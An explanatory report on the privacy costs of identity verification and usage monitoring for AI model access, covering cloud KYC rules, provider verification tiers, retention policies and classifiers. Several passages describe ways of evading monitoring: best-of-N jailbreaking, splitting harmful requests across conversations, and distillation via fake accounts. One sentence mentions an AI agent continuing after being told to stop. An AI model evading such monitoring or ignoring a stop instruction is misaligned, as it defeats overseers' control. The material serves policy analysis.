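# Privacy costs of identity checks and usage monitoring for access to AI models

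## Identity checks and usage monitoring: what they are and what they are for

Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) models use identity checks and usage monitoring to try to stop people from misusing them. An identity check establishes who a customer is, and usage monitoring examines what the customer does with the model. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, can do both because they keep their strongest models on computers they control and answer requests over the internet. Neither measure covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025).

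"Know your customer", or KYC, is the banking term for a duty or practice of verifying who a customer is before or while serving them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same duty for companies that rent out computing power for training AI. For a Claude user, KYC can mean photographing a passport and taking a live selfie. In usage monitoring, software or people examine what customers send to a model and what it returns, to find misuse. The software relies on classifiers, which are models that label a conversation or action as suspect or harmless.

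### The path of one request

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists what the company collects about ChatGPT users. At sign-up, OpenAI takes a name, contact details, login credentials and a date of birth. If the user pays for a subscription, it also collects payment information and a transaction history. Security partners may give OpenAI further information about the user to help guard against fraud and abuse. If the user has to prove their age or identity, OpenAI or a vendor working for it collects that evidence too.

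On each visit, the customer's browser or phone sends OpenAI its IP address (the number that locates a device on the internet), the time, the operating system, and device identifiers. OpenAI uses the IP address to estimate the customer's location.

The prompt comes next, and it is usually the most revealing item. It includes the typed words, any files, photographs or recordings the customer attaches, and data from other services the customer has connected. A classifier can examine the prompt on arrival. Bengio and colleagues write that a provider can also examine the model's internal computations, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and the answer itself. OpenAI tells its users that it monitors any content they submit or exchange on its platforms to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse.

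Data retention means keeping prompts and outputs for a set period after the model has answered. A ChatGPT user can delete a conversation, but OpenAI may still keep data from accounts it has banned or data it is legally required to keep.

Many requests reach a model through an API, an interface that lets software send requests, rather than through a chat window. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) described this arrangement before chatbots were common, in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*. A business builds the provider's model into its own product and sends data to it through the API. Because the business is the provider's customer, an identity check verifies the business rather than its users, whose names the provider may never learn.

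By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for a limited period. These can contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Some business customers obtain zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs after processing them, with narrow exceptions. OpenAI has to approve each of these customers. One exception is that it retains uploaded images for manual review if a classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse material. ZDR limits what the provider keeps after it responds, but the provider's machines still have to process the prompt.

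### Knowing who someone is and knowing what they do

Account details, payment records, device data and identity documents mostly identify a user, while prompts and outputs show what that user is doing. Either kind of record reveals fairly little without the other. A list of ChatGPT subscribers shows that certain people pay for a popular product. A conversation about a miscarriage or a gambling debt, with no name attached, is intimate but isn't linked to a particular person. Combining the two kinds of record shows that a specific, named person has the gambling debt. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, makes this point about people who use a chatbot as a therapist or close friend, saying that attaching their confidences to a verified identity could cause a wide range of privacy harms.

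Joining identity records to usage records also puts a person's conversations from many months and several accounts under one name. An investigator or a thief can then start from that person and look up everything they asked. The consultancy Forrester, in *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, counts "easier and more accurate user correlation and activity tracking" among the benefits for the company, while privacy advocates worry about the same capability.

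Some form of this link usually exists before an identity check, though. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, lists names, billing addresses, card data, IP addresses, access times and device identifiers as information that such companies already collect. For a paying customer, who is seldom anonymous, the check makes the existing link more reliable and adds an identity document and an image of the person's face to the file. Someone who has used a free account under an invented name loses much more privacy. Usage monitoring also collects identifying information, because people type their own names, employers and addresses into prompts.

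Companies can store identity records separately from usage records. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a contractor called Persona holds the identity documents and selfies, and Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems. Someone who broke into only Anthropic's systems should therefore find no passport scans. But Anthropic's staff can open the verification records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, so the separation protects customers better against outsiders than against Anthropic.

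### The misuses that providers look for

Proponents of these measures repeatedly cite six kinds of misuse. Each kind is detected by different signs, and a measure that works well against one may be useless against another.

| Misuse | What mainly gives it away | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons work | Content | The dangerous questions are specific, and few people have a legitimate need for the answers |
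| Planned violence | Content, then identity | The threat appears in the text; a name matters once someone has to intervene |
| Cyberattacks | Content together with identity | Attackers and defenders make many of the same requests |
| Fraud | Content and patterns across accounts | One persuasive message looks ordinary; hundreds of near-copies do not |
| Copying a model by mass querying | Patterns across accounts | Each question is harmless by itself |
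| Return of banned users | Identity | The provider wants to keep out a person, whatever that person now asks |

In 2025, concern about weapons development did more to tighten monitoring than concern about any other misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models that year, including real-time monitoring, because the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. An identity check adds little at the moment of a request, but it becomes useful when a laboratory with a good reason to make such requests wants the block on them lifted.

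Legitimate and malicious requests for help with cyberattacks normally look the same. A security firm and a criminal looking for holes in a bank's systems may send identical prompts, and no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. BlueDot Impact gives the example that a genuine security firm might reasonably get such help, but an unknown entity in North Korea should not.

Providers have responded with tiered access, giving stronger capabilities only to customers who pass stricter checks. In its application form *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks companies and security practitioners for additional identification and a description of their professional use. Individuals who want OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*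 (2026) has had three tiers since October 6, 2026. Such schemes may require the customers with the most sensitive work both to identify themselves and to let the provider keep records of their use. In July 2026, Anthropic required participants to have data retention switched on, and it told organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) to set up a separate workspace without ZDR.

A model can be copied through distillation, in which a large, expensive system helps to teach a smaller, cheaper one (eWeek, *AI Model Distillation Explained*, 2026). Developers use it legitimately on their own models, but a rival can also do it without permission by sending a model enormous numbers of questions and training on the answers. According to Bouchard, a commentator on AI, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using 24,000 fake accounts for 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per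 account. A busy programmer could plausibly produce that many, so detecting the campaign requires comparing accounts with one another, including those of honest customers. An ID requirement would make each fake account more expensive to open, but it would not stop real people from opening accounts and lending them out.

The most straightforward use of identity checks is to keep out banned users. A user banned by email address can return with a new one. Checking payment cards or device identifiers makes returning harder, and checking a government document makes it harder still.

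### Where the idea comes from

Identity checks and usage monitoring for AI are modelled on banking rules. Governments require banks to identify their customers to help prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, and a bank that notices a suspicious transaction must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the government about the customer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites these rules when it suggests that AI developers could vet people who want models with "dual-use" capabilities (those with both harmless and harmful uses). BlueDot Impact applies the whole process to AI: verify the customer, ask about intended use, draw up a risk profile, monitor inputs and outputs, and report suspicious activity to law enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controls on the computing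 power behind AI, calls KYC ("know your customer") for AI "a natural extension of its success in finance". This assumes that the bank rules have succeeded. The analogy is also imperfect because a bank transfer record consists of an amount, a date and two parties, whereas a prompt can contain anything a person can write.

### Four kinds of privacy cost

People who object to these measures on privacy grounds may have separate harms in mind. One is exposure, in which somebody reads, copies or publishes what the customer gave to the provider. This risk lasts as long as the records exist, and it extends to contractors. Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) reports on an intrusion at an identity-checking firm that lasted more than a year. Exposure can also be lawful, as when a provider hands records to the police.

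A customer whom a classifier flags by mistake may lose an account or have a stranger read the conversation. When Anthropic changed its privacy policy in the summer of 2026, a spokesperson said the new ID requests concerned a small subset of users with flagged accounts and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The checks use a passport or driver's licence, a selfie and a template of the face's geometry. An innocent user would therefore be handing over some of their most sensitive data to correct an error they didn't make. Anthropic also mentions verification prompts for certain capabilities and for routine integrity checks, so users can be asked for ID without being flagged.

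Identity checks exclude some people who have done nothing suspicious. Anthropic accepts physical photo IDs from most countries, but refuses expired documents, temporary paper IDs and mobile driver's licences. Someone who is waiting for a new passport or has no suitable phone may fail the check. Others could pass but decide it isn't worth the trouble, and the paperwork may be more of a burden for small businesses than for large ones.

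Self-censorship is the hardest of the four to observe because it leaves the provider no complaints or appeals to count. This chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful behaviour because they think someone is watching them. For example, a user might type a question about a symptom, a drug or an extremist group and then delete it. This can happen even if nobody reads the logs and no classifier makes a mistake.

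### The case for and the case against

One argument for identity checks is that, in Anthropic's words, "being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that checks deter misuse, because people behave better when access is tied to a verified identity and an auditable record, and a provider can withdraw access from those who do not. The argument that probably persuades most security professionals is that checks allow wider access, since a company that cannot tell defenders from attackers has to refuse both or serve both. OpenAI says that vetting lets it offer riskier capabilities to more defenders, but concedes that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse."

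Privacy advocates answer that a collection of identity documents is itself a danger. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) calls the collections created by age checks "honey pots" for hackers, and the same reasoning applies to passports gathered for access to AI. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI in use, observes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy directly, in a way that monitoring a model's training does not, and that the law on such monitoring has not kept up with the technology. Critics also doubt that the checks will stay confined to a few risky capabilities. Avis (2026), in the newsletter *Papers at the Front Door*, fears that one AI-assisted crime will give regulators an excuse for identity checks on everyone. Her example is a series of attacks on South Korean financial firms in which the intruder used Anthropic's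 Claude Code alongside a free Chinese tool. The security company CrowdStrike traced a suspect through folders he had left open on the internet, and Avis concludes that no register of AI users would have done better. That is a fair point about finding culprits, but supporters would reply that identity checks are also meant to keep such people from getting an account at all.

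## How AI and cloud providers verify customers

Early proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI targeted cloud companies, which rent out the computing power for training models, rather than companies that run chatbots. Few customers can afford the computing power needed to train a leading model, so a government could check all of them without troubling many other people.

### A scheme for the largest training runs

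In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim propose that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers whose computing reaches a set threshold. They suggest starting at the total number of arithmetic operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models in 2023. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold then. Because GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, any customer near the threshold could afford to comply. The government would review the threshold regularly as training methods became more efficient.

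Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, so they can measure a customer's computing use without looking at its code or data. A customer approaching the threshold would have to supply proof of incorporation, a registered address, and the names of its directors and board members. The cloud company would also record the date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of key staff and of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against official registers and ask in general terms what the computing was for. Egan and Heim add that such checks could stop a rogue AI system from renting computing power, since it could not prove it was a legal entity.

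The cloud company would then report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a US sanctions list, having unclear funding, and requesting far more computing power than the leading models need. Other signs are weaker evidence. For example, a company could be reported partly because one of its directors has a post at a research institute in a "country of concern", though many scientists who have done nothing wrong hold such posts.

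Egan and Heim acknowledge that a cloud company would struggle to confirm what a customer is doing. Some cloud companies sell confidential computing, which processes data in isolated hardware designed to stop the machine's operator from reading it. Egan and Heim therefore suggest looking at the type of chips a customer orders and how these are networked, because training a model and running a finished one usually need different setups.

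A customer could also avoid the threshold by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. Bank customers similarly broke up large cash deposits to stay below a $10,000 reporting limit. To detect split training runs, cloud companies would have to share customer information with competitors, which US antitrust law may restrict.

The scheme would intrude little on the public's privacy because it would cover so few customers, but this also limits what it could prevent. Some smaller models already raise concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and they would fall below the threshold. Egan and Heim accept this, arguing that checks on all AI development would gather too much information to be useful. Their scheme also does not cover the use of finished models, so it would not affect someone who asks a chatbot to write malware.

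### The US cloud rule of 2024

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) was much broader. It set no computing threshold for identity checks, so they would have applied to every foreign customer of a US cloud company, including people on free trials. It also defined cloud products broadly, including proxy services, domain name services, and the networks that deliver web content, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a note for clients of the law firm Fenwick.

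Before opening an account, the cloud company would have had to collect the customer's name, street address, email address, phone number and means of payment. It would then have verified the customer's identity, through documents or in some other way. It would also have recorded the IP address, date and time whenever the customer used or administered the account. The company would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. A long-standing customer's file could show when and roughly where they had worked over many years.

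The proposal was aimed at foreign customers and exempted US citizens and residents. But it would have required cloud companies to establish whether each new customer was a "U.S. person" and to exercise "reasonable due diligence" when someone claimed to be one. Many Americans would therefore have had to identify themselves to qualify for the exemption.

Cloud companies would have sent the government a yearly certification and, in some cases, a report on a particular customer. The certification would mainly have described the company's procedures, with totals such as the number of foreign accounts it had not verified. A company would have had 15 days to report on a customer once it knew that a foreign person's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have contained the customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, the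 amount of computing, the planned dates, and any security breaches in the previous four years that had exposed the model.

Cloud companies could also apply to the U.S. Department of Commerce for an exemption from the identity programme if they had a good system for spotting and responding to "red flags" in their customers' behaviour. Commerce would consider whether a company cooperated voluntarily with police investigations and whether it helped to develop privacy-preserving ways of sharing data. In effect, a company could replace some identity checks with more monitoring. This might not give customers any more privacy, because monitoring for suspicious activity may reveal more about them than their passports would.

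The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off US cloud services but opposed the method. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF argued that the measures would be ineffective and make US cloud companies less competitive. It warned that creating and sharing customer records would expose customers to new privacy risks.

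The proposal partly addressed the privacy objection. It would have required cloud companies to protect the records with measures such as encryption, limit access to staff who needed it, and refuse to share them with third parties unless the law allowed it. These protections would have helped against thieves and curious employees but done much less to limit government access, since one stated purpose of the records was to "facilitate law enforcement requests" for them.

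Egan and Heim, who support KYC, share the worry that a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers would drive business away from US companies, and they present targeted checks as the cheaper alternative. They expect the burden to be low because their scheme would cover only a few customers of a few large cloud companies. That reasoning does not apply to the Commerce proposal, which would have required even small hosting firms to check every foreigner who wanted a trial account.

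Commerce had not finalised the rule by March 2025, and by then the proposal had lost part of its legal basis. It rested on two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, directs Commerce to propose KYC requirements for cloud services, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls. The second was President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, according to the legal database CounselStack. The revocation weakened the legal basis for the reports on AI training more than that for identity checks, which the 2021 order still supports.

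### Chinese companies and rented chips

Since then, Congress and Commerce have focused on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips they aren't allowed to buy. Renting them was legal for years. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. For example, a Chinese company could use restricted American chips in a Malaysian data centre as long as the chips stayed there.

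The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau explicit authority to control such access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). A companion bill was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). The act leaves the bureau to decide which customers and chips it would cover. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill and argues that closing the gap will require cloud companies to adopt KYC controls, because companies controlled by the Chinese Communist Party have already trained models on American chips through the cloud. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends that the Senate widen the bill's definition of cloud services, which could bring in more companies and their customers.

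Before the Senate acted, the Commerce Department put its own rule into force on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the rule. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

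The licence requirement applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing speed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this total can include several data centres if they are linked and share work. The law firm advises operators to consider keeping computing for customers from the listed countries separate from the rest. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

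This rule is closer to Egan and Heim's scheme than to the 2024 proposal, because it concerns large customers and who owns them. It may still lead data centres to ask what a customer is doing, because the licence requirement does not apply to recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. A data centre that relies on this exception needs some evidence that its customer is running a recommendation system and not training a chatbot.

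Two other bills from 2026 are less demanding. The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). The other bill, which concerns access to the models themselves, would have federal officials write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

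The cloud measures do not cover people who only chat with a finished model. AI companies have designed their own checks for these users, although Anthropic gives compliance with its legal obligations as one reason for its checks.

### A check at Anthropic, step by step

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic was introducing identity and business verification for "a few use cases". It lists three reasons for asking for ID: certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, and "other safety and compliance measures". The third is so vague that users can't reliably predict whether they will have to show ID.

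A user who receives the request must show an original, undamaged and legible photo ID. Anthropic rejects photocopies, scans and screenshots, presumably because someone could submit a stolen picture of a passport. It may also require a live selfie, which helps show that the person holding the document is its owner.

Anthropic's contractor Persona stores the images, but Anthropic is legally the "data controller", the organisation that decides how personal data is used and how long it is kept. Anthropic's contracts allow Persona and its other fraud-prevention partners to use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. Anthropic promises not to train its models on the data or share it for marketing, but it will hand data over in response to a valid legal demand. Its help page on the check does not specify how long Persona keeps a passport image.

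To be verified, an organisation gives its legal name, address and business registration number. The person applying on its behalf must also show photo ID and may have to take a selfie. An employee may therefore have to give personal documents and an image of their face to a contractor their employer did not choose. If the employee refuses, a colleague has to do it.

A check can fail because of a blurry photo, an expired document, a mistyped registration number or a technical fault. The user gets several attempts and can then contact Anthropic through a form. Anthropic says users resolve most failures by retaking the photo in better light or using a different ID.

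According to its help page, Anthropic may ban an account after verification for many reasons, including repeated violations of its rules. Someone can therefore leave their passport details with Persona, prove who they are, and still lose their account. People who lose their accounts have a separate appeal to Anthropic's Safeguards team, which investigates why the account was disabled.

### Stronger capabilities for verified customers

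A company may ask more of customers who want riskier capabilities, as Anthropic does through its Cyber Verification Program. Claude normally blocks some security work, but it blocks less for approved customers. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
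| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All applicants verify their identity and describe their security work. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also attest that they carry out background checks and that staff use devices the organisation controls. An in-house team gives its name, approximate size and leader's name. It must also show its skill, for example through staff certificates, conference talks or a redacted report of a past test. A small testing firm may need to supply a redacted contract or a client reference. Applicants therefore give Anthropic information about employees and clients, who may have no dealings with the company.

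Anthropic reviews every application for its Specialized Access tier "in depth in collaboration with the US government". A bank or power company outside the US that applies must therefore accept that American officials will help assess it. Some organisations may find this a greater obstacle than a passport check.

Even after approval, participants must by default let Anthropic retain their data, and people must be able to review conversations that the automated system flags. Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, does not yet support this human review, so most customers who use Claude through Bedrock cannot join the programme. On a Google cloud service, a customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model it uses. Anthropic says retention lets it monitor for harmful use and "detect bad actors".

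Providers require both identity checks and monitoring for security testers because each makes up for a weakness in the other. An initial check cannot show what an approved tester will do later, or whether someone has stolen the tester's password. Monitoring may reveal that a user is writing an exploit, but not whether that user has permission to attack the target. A security firm therefore has to identify itself and give up some secrecy about its work, even though its prompts may describe weaknesses in clients' systems that no attacker has found yet.

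Anthropic has eased this demand for some customers. By late October 2026, organisations that already had an exemption from retention for its Fable or Mythos models could use the programme with zero data retention (ZDR), instead of setting up a separate workspace without ZDR. Anthropic also plans Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. These options help organisations that have negotiated special terms, but retention will probably still apply to an independent researcher on a standard subscription, who is unlikely to have an exemption.

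The programme also has rules about the clients of security companies, whom an ordinary API check would not identify. A security company needs separate approval for each service it sells. In an approved "managed service", the company's own staff use Claude, and its clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. By December, Anthropic was also accepting applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic can leave the company's clients unidentified because they never control the model.

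Supporters of identity checks can point to tiers like these, which OpenAI also uses for cyber work, to answer the fear that everyone will eventually have to show a passport. If a company can verify the few people who want to develop exploits, it has less reason to verify everyone else. Anthropic tells developers they do not need its programme for everyday work such as reviewing code, patching known flaws and sorting security alerts.

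This argument is fairly convincing for identity checks but much weaker for monitoring. To know which requests to block, Anthropic has to run classifiers on requests from people who never applied to the programme. Tiers also don't guarantee that ordinary users will avoid ID checks, since Anthropic can ask for ID during routine integrity checks. As its models improve, a company can also start requiring a check for work that didn't need one before. Anthropic has warned that users outside the programme may be blocked when they analyse malware or test exploits, both common tasks for defenders.

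### Who cannot pass

Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries but not all, so even someone with a valid passport can be shut out. It does not accept student cards or employee badges. Anthropic suggests trying a different ID, but someone whose only document is damaged will have to replace it or ask Anthropic for help.

Face matching, which compares a selfie with an ID photo, can also make errors by rejecting the rightful owner or accepting an impostor. The company running the check chooses how close a match to require, and a stricter setting keeps out more impostors but rejects more honest users. An old photo, poor lighting or a change in someone's appearance makes a wrongful rejection more likely. If the software works less well for some ethnic or age groups, members of those groups will have to repeat the check or appeal more often, even when everyone faces the same rule. Anthropic's help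 page gives no failure rates, overall or by group, so readers can't tell from it how many honest users the check turns away.

Other people pass the identity check but still can't get the access they need. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so a freelance tester who develops exploits cannot get Red Team Access under their own name. A smaller testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. These rules make it harder to set up a fake security firm, but they also exclude real firms that are less than a year old and lack such proof.

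Anthropic also considers where an organisation operates and whom it serves. It looks at local laws, the risk that someone will divert the capabilities, and whether a government could force the organisation to share its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns about a tool for breaking into computers, but they mean that an honest company can be denied access because of the government it operates under.

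Applicants Anthropic rejects can keep using its generally available models and can reapply after seven days. Reapplying may help a firm that forgot to upload a certificate, but it is much less likely to help one rejected because of the country it works in.

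## How providers monitor what customers do

Providers monitor customers who pass an identity check as well as the many who never face one. Software examines each request as it arrives, and most requests are then only stored. If the software finds something suspicious, the conversation may go to slower automated analysis and a human reviewer before the provider decides what to do about the account. Software does most of this work because API customers send very large numbers of small requests, many written by other programs, as Ansari points out.

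### Checks before the reply arrives

The first check covers the customer's prompt and the model's reply. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes classifiers that examine both and block harmful content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

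Nobody at the company reads the request at this stage. The customer receives the reply or a refusal, sometimes after a delay. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, some biological and cybersecurity requests go through an extra automated check, and OpenAI may then withhold the answer. OpenAI tells users that a notice about the check does not in itself mean they have broken a rule.

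These checks have become much cheaper to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a system that combines ordinary classifiers with small "probes" that examine the model's internal computations. The system needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of the paper's baseline classifier. With running costs this low, a provider has little financial reason to check only a sample of conversations, so honest users should expect software to examine everything they type.

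Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers outside the live conversation to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. These classifiers can take longer than the live checks because no customer is waiting for them.

### Why providers look beyond single requests

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that some attacks can be seen only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. It also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, whose many steps may each look harmless alone.

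OpenAI gives the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that, according to OpenAI, each request looks like ordinary research until someone reads them together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that attackers may coordinate across accounts. The company also wants to detect misbehaving AI agents, such as one that keeps working after the user has told it to stop.

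Providers also monitor usage because a thief with a stolen password can use an account that has already passed an identity check. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says such thefts are hard to detect unless the provider can monitor traffic and notice abnormal behaviour.

A provider could detect some of these examples without keeping the text of conversations. It could notice hundreds of failed jailbreaks by counting blocked prompts for each account. A stolen password might show up as a login from a new country or a sudden jump in use. The split requests are a better argument for keeping text, because if a classifier labels each conversation harmless, there are no warnings to count.

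OpenAI also accepts that it needs some context over time, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), although it is promoting a system in which its staff cannot read the stored text. The rivals' agreement gives the argument some weight. But neither company's explanation gives the number of attacks found only by comparing stored conversations, so it is hard to judge how much the extra retention achieves.

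### What providers keep, and for how long

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. Organisations could keep zero data retention (ZDR) for older models, but not for Claude Fable 5 or for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners. Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero ...", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

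Anthropic has since partly relaxed the rule. By November 2026, the rule covered six models, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can temporarily get zero data retention for the Fable models in their own internal applications. This exception is meant to last until they can store the records in cloud accounts they control, though Anthropic may withdraw it. Anthropic's live classifiers still examine these organisations' requests.

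OpenAI deletes its API abuse logs after 30 days by default, but keeps them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. It can also make particular models ineligible for a customer's zero data retention if it gives written notice. Under an arrangement called Safety Retention, OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and have people review it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". A business that has promised its clients that nobody will store their data therefore depends on an exemption that OpenAI can withdraw.

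Google Cloud sells access to models from Google and other companies. Its terms for all of them are in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

| Service | What the provider keeps | How long | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Temporary ZDR for eligible organisations using Fable |
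| OpenAI's API | Logs that may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days by default | Customers OpenAI has approved for ZDR or a similar exemption |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Prompts, if a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement |
| Google Cloud, "Google Frontier Models" | Prompts and responses, which Google "may" log | Up to 30 days | A Master Agreement rules out human review, but not logging |
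| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | ZDR for some models, if the model's developer approves |
| Claude and ChatGPT consumer plans | Conversations | Set by separate consumer terms | No ZDR |

Google's longest retention period, 90 days, is for its ordinary models and covers only prompts connected with suspicious activity. Google keeps the "Advanced AI" log for 30 days, but that log contains everything, so it exposes most honest customers more despite the shorter period.

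Records stored with one company may still be available to another. Anthropic says that data retained through Google Cloud stays there, but Google Cloud tells customers that to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, they must allow it to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

The 30-day limits apply only to records kept for monitoring. OpenAI also stores some data to make its products work, and it keeps saved API conversations until the customer deletes them. A developer who reads only the abuse-monitoring terms could underestimate how much data OpenAI holds.

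When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, it told users of its Free, Pro and Max plans that nothing would change for them because it already kept their conversations. The Next Web notes that zero data retention (ZDR) has never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans either.

### Searching the stored conversations

Once a provider has stored conversations, its software can compare them across weeks and accounts. Anthropic has described one method it used to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model summarised what customers were doing and then summarised the summaries to identify users who might be causing harm. Human reviewers checked those users before Anthropic took any action.

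This method can find kinds of misuse that nobody thought to train a classifier for. It is also more open-ended than a search for a known threat, because to detect unfamiliar patterns the software has to summarise the activity of honest customers too. Those summaries create a new record of what those customers were doing.

Google's terms for its Frontier Models allow it to analyse usage patterns and break prompts into "anonymized shingles". In text analysis, shingles are short overlapping fragments that let software find near-copies without comparing whole documents. This could help detect fraud or mass querying, where the same wording recurs, but it would be less useful against the person in OpenAI's example, whose questions have little wording in common.

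OpenAI also searches for known material using blocklists and hash-matching, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already identified as illegal or harmful. Reports from other users can also start an investigation.

### From a flag to a risk level

A single flag rarely decides what happens to an account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system, introduced with GPT-5, that sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Anthropic likewise bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account.

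When a provider adds up violations by account, one misbehaving user of a business's product can endanger access for everyone who uses it. OpenAI therefore asks businesses that build its models into their products to send a "safety identifier" with each request, a code that stays the same for each user. If OpenAI's systems detect too much suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may suspend only the user concerned, or the entire organisation if the business has not supplied identifiers.

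This gives businesses a strong reason to make their users traceable. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes the identifier as a stable way to trace activity to an individual. The identifier extends monitoring to the businesses' own users, who may not know that OpenAI is involved.

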